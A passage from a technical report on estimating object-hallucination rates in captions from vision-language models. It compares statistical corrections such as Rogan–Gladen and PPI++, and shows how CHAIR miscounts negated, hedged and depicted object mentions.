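| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.1 | ±2.0 |
| PPI++ | ±2.4 | ±1.7 |

With a miss rate of 30%, the object set adds little precision once people have labelled 500 mentions. Two of the methods that use it are less precise than using the human labels alone, and PPI++ is only as precise as about 600 human labels. With a miss rate of 5%, PPI++ is as precise as about 1,200 human labels. This agrees with simulations cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, in which PPI++ had its biggest advantage over the Rogan–Gladen correction when the automatic judge was poor.

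The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the labelled mentions are not a random sample. For example, an evaluator might label extra hallucinated mentions to estimate f, which would distort prediction-powered inference but not the estimates of m and f. Mentions from the same clip aren't independent, so with either method the margins of error should come from resampling whole clips.

### Errors that a better object set cannot fix

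Some scoring errors come from how a metric processes the caption. "No cars are visible" mentions cars without claiming that any are present. If the object set correctly leaves out "car", CHAIR may count the mention as a hallucination.

Hsu and colleagues collected 25,497 object mentions from the five models' captions and had GPT-4o judge whether each one claimed that the object was there. When two people checked 250 of the labels, they agreed with GPT-4o on about 91%. The mentions that made no such claim fell into four groups:

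- negations, such as "no people are visible"
- hedges, such as "possibly a remote control"
- purposes, such as "a bench for people to sit on"
- depictions, such as "a painting of a ship"

CHAIR counted about half of these mentions as hallucinations. These mentions are rare in ordinary captions, making up 1.3% of object mentions for LLaVA-1.5 and 4–5% for the four newer models. But the newer models also hallucinate much less, so these mentions account for 28–37% of the hallucinations CHAIR counts for them, compared with about 2% for LLaVA-1.5. For a recent model, these mentions can be as large a problem as missing labels.

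Using a language model to read the captions only partly helps. THRONE, a metric that uses a language model to judge whether a caption implies an object exists, handled nearly all negations correctly but counted 55–62% of hedges as hallucinations. ALOHa's prompt instructs GPT-3.5 to mark uncertain objects with "possibly", and ALOHa then leaves them out. For "a fork or a knife", ALOHa scores only the better match.

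It is debatable whether a hedged mention of an object should count as a claim. Excluding hedged mentions means a model can lower its hallucination rate by writing "possibly" before every doubtful object, while counting them in full penalizes a hedged mistake as much as one stated as fact. Reporting hedged mentions separately avoids having to choose between these two methods.

Word matching causes further errors, such as mistaking the colour orange for the fruit. CHAIR treats "mother" as a synonym for "person", so it accepts the word for any woman in the picture. An object set also can't show that a caption gives the wrong number of dogs, puts the cat on the wrong chair or describes an object at the wrong point in the video.

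Prediction-powered inference corrects for the metric's misreadings as well as the detector's mistakes if human annotators read each object mention in its sentence and judge whether it is a false claim. If they only list the classes visible in each clip, "no cars are visible" still counts as a hallucination after the correction.
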